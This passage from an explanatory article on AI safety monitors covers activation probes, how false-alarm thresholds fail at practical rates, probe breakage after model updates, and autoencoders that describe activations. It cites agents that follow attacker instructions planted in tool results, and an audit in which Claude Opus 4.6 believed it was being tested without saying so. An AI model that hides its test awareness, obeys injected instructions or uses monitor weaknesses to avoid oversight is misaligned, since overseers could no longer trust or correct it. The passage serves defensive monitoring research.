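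A rule that checks only which elements are present can also flag harmless messages. A customer might write, "My bank told me never to lend my identity to anyone." Both elements are present, but the bank is giving a warning, not making a request. To distinguish this message from the scam, the monitor would have to represent who is asking whom to do what.

No rule built from these elements would catch the fraudster who poses as a cousin, because neither element depends on whether the phone number in the request matches the cousin's real one. Rules can therefore extend a monitor to new combinations of elements it already detects, but not to elements it can't detect.

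### Good rankings and useless alarms

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the false-alarm rates that developers can accept. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless messages and 100 frauds. If 60 harmless messages score higher than every fraud and the other 940 score lower, the AUROC is 0.94. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor flags 50 harmless messages and no frauds.

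*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test with AI agents. The agents read tool results containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry them out. Each case had ten attempts. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with at least one unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases, gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%.

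Repeated attempts explain part of the difficulty. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A developer who pays for a human review whenever any attempt triggers an alarm therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one based on the false-alarm rate per attempt. Gao attributes the failure of the 10% thresholds to a difference between the cases used to set them and the test cases. False alarms adding up over several attempts don't explain the failure, because Gao had set the thresholds using whole cases.

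Gao also tested monitors on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data. A monitor that used both the words and the activations had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught only 64% of high-stakes messages, partly because its threshold, meant to keep false alarms below 5%, was so cautious that the actual rate was 0.7%. A monitor that used the words alone caught 38%.

The threshold had to be conservative because there were few harmless examples to set it with. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The false-alarm rate is the share of future harmless examples that score above this threshold, and the probability that it exceeds α is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the developer needs 59 examples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate of at most 1%, the developer needs 299.

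This calculation needs only harmless examples, so a developer can limit false alarms before anyone has seen the lending fraud. The developer still needs real or realistic cases of the fraud to measure how many the monitor would catch.

### After the backbone changes

A monitor can also stop working when the developer updates the model it monitors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the original probes on the new activations. The four kinds of probe were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that call for refusal.

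Storing the weights less precisely did little damage to the probes, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of these tests. After fine-tuning with low-rank matrices, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about 14% it ended up below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all their tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. These percentages count several layers and training runs of the same probes, so they don't describe thousands of independent monitors.

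Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The models therefore still represented the distinctions, but fine-tuning had moved them away from the directions the old probes used. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by learning a map between the old and new activations for the same texts. This met Duan's standard for a successful repair in all 111 tests where the probe needed repair.

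A probe can fail even when its AUROC barely changes, because an update can shift all its scores without changing their order. For example, if the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of those inputs. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the same threshold then flags about 15% of harmless inputs.

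In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. They kept the probes and threshold fixed while replacing the underlying model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

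The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 comparisons in the first part of the study, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. It at least doubled in only 2 of 9 in the second part, which mostly compared successive chat models or training stages. The two parts also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

Updating a model can also make its monitor too lenient, which is harder to notice because people don't complain about missing alarms. When Shire and Kim moved from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been. The monitor also caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, though the AUROC was still 0.973.

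To explain these changes, Shire and Kim compared the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before and after each update. They adjusted each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. The adjusted scores predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially. Most of the damage therefore came from a simple shift and stretch of the scores.

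A developer can fix this without new labels by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts on the new backbone and using the scores to choose a new threshold. This returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. Duan's method, which maps new activations back to old ones, preserved the ranking, but with one type of map the false-alarm rate still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every comparison. A developer who maps activations back should therefore also reset the probe's threshold.

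The backbone may also first learn about the identity wallet from an update. If the new version is trained on recent text that includes news reports of the lending fraud, it could have a feature that separates the fraud from honest requests. The old probe would have no weights fitted to that feature, and resetting the threshold would not change the probe's weights. The developer would have to retrain the probe, ideally with some examples of the fraud.

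### Looking for harms without naming them first

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could therefore miss more of what leads a model to misbehave. Lindsey gives the model's improvement as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards research that can help safety within 6 to 18 months.

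Tools that translate activations into words might reduce the blind spot that McKenzie and colleagues describe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the monitored model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples of a harm. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

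A description such as "a bank asks the customer to hand over an identity" could alert a reviewer to the lending fraud before anyone had trained a probe for it. The reviewer, whether a person or another model, would still have to recognise that banks don't normally ask for this. Both copies start from the monitored model, so they may have no better concept of the fraud than that model does, and may describe only the fraud's familiar parts.
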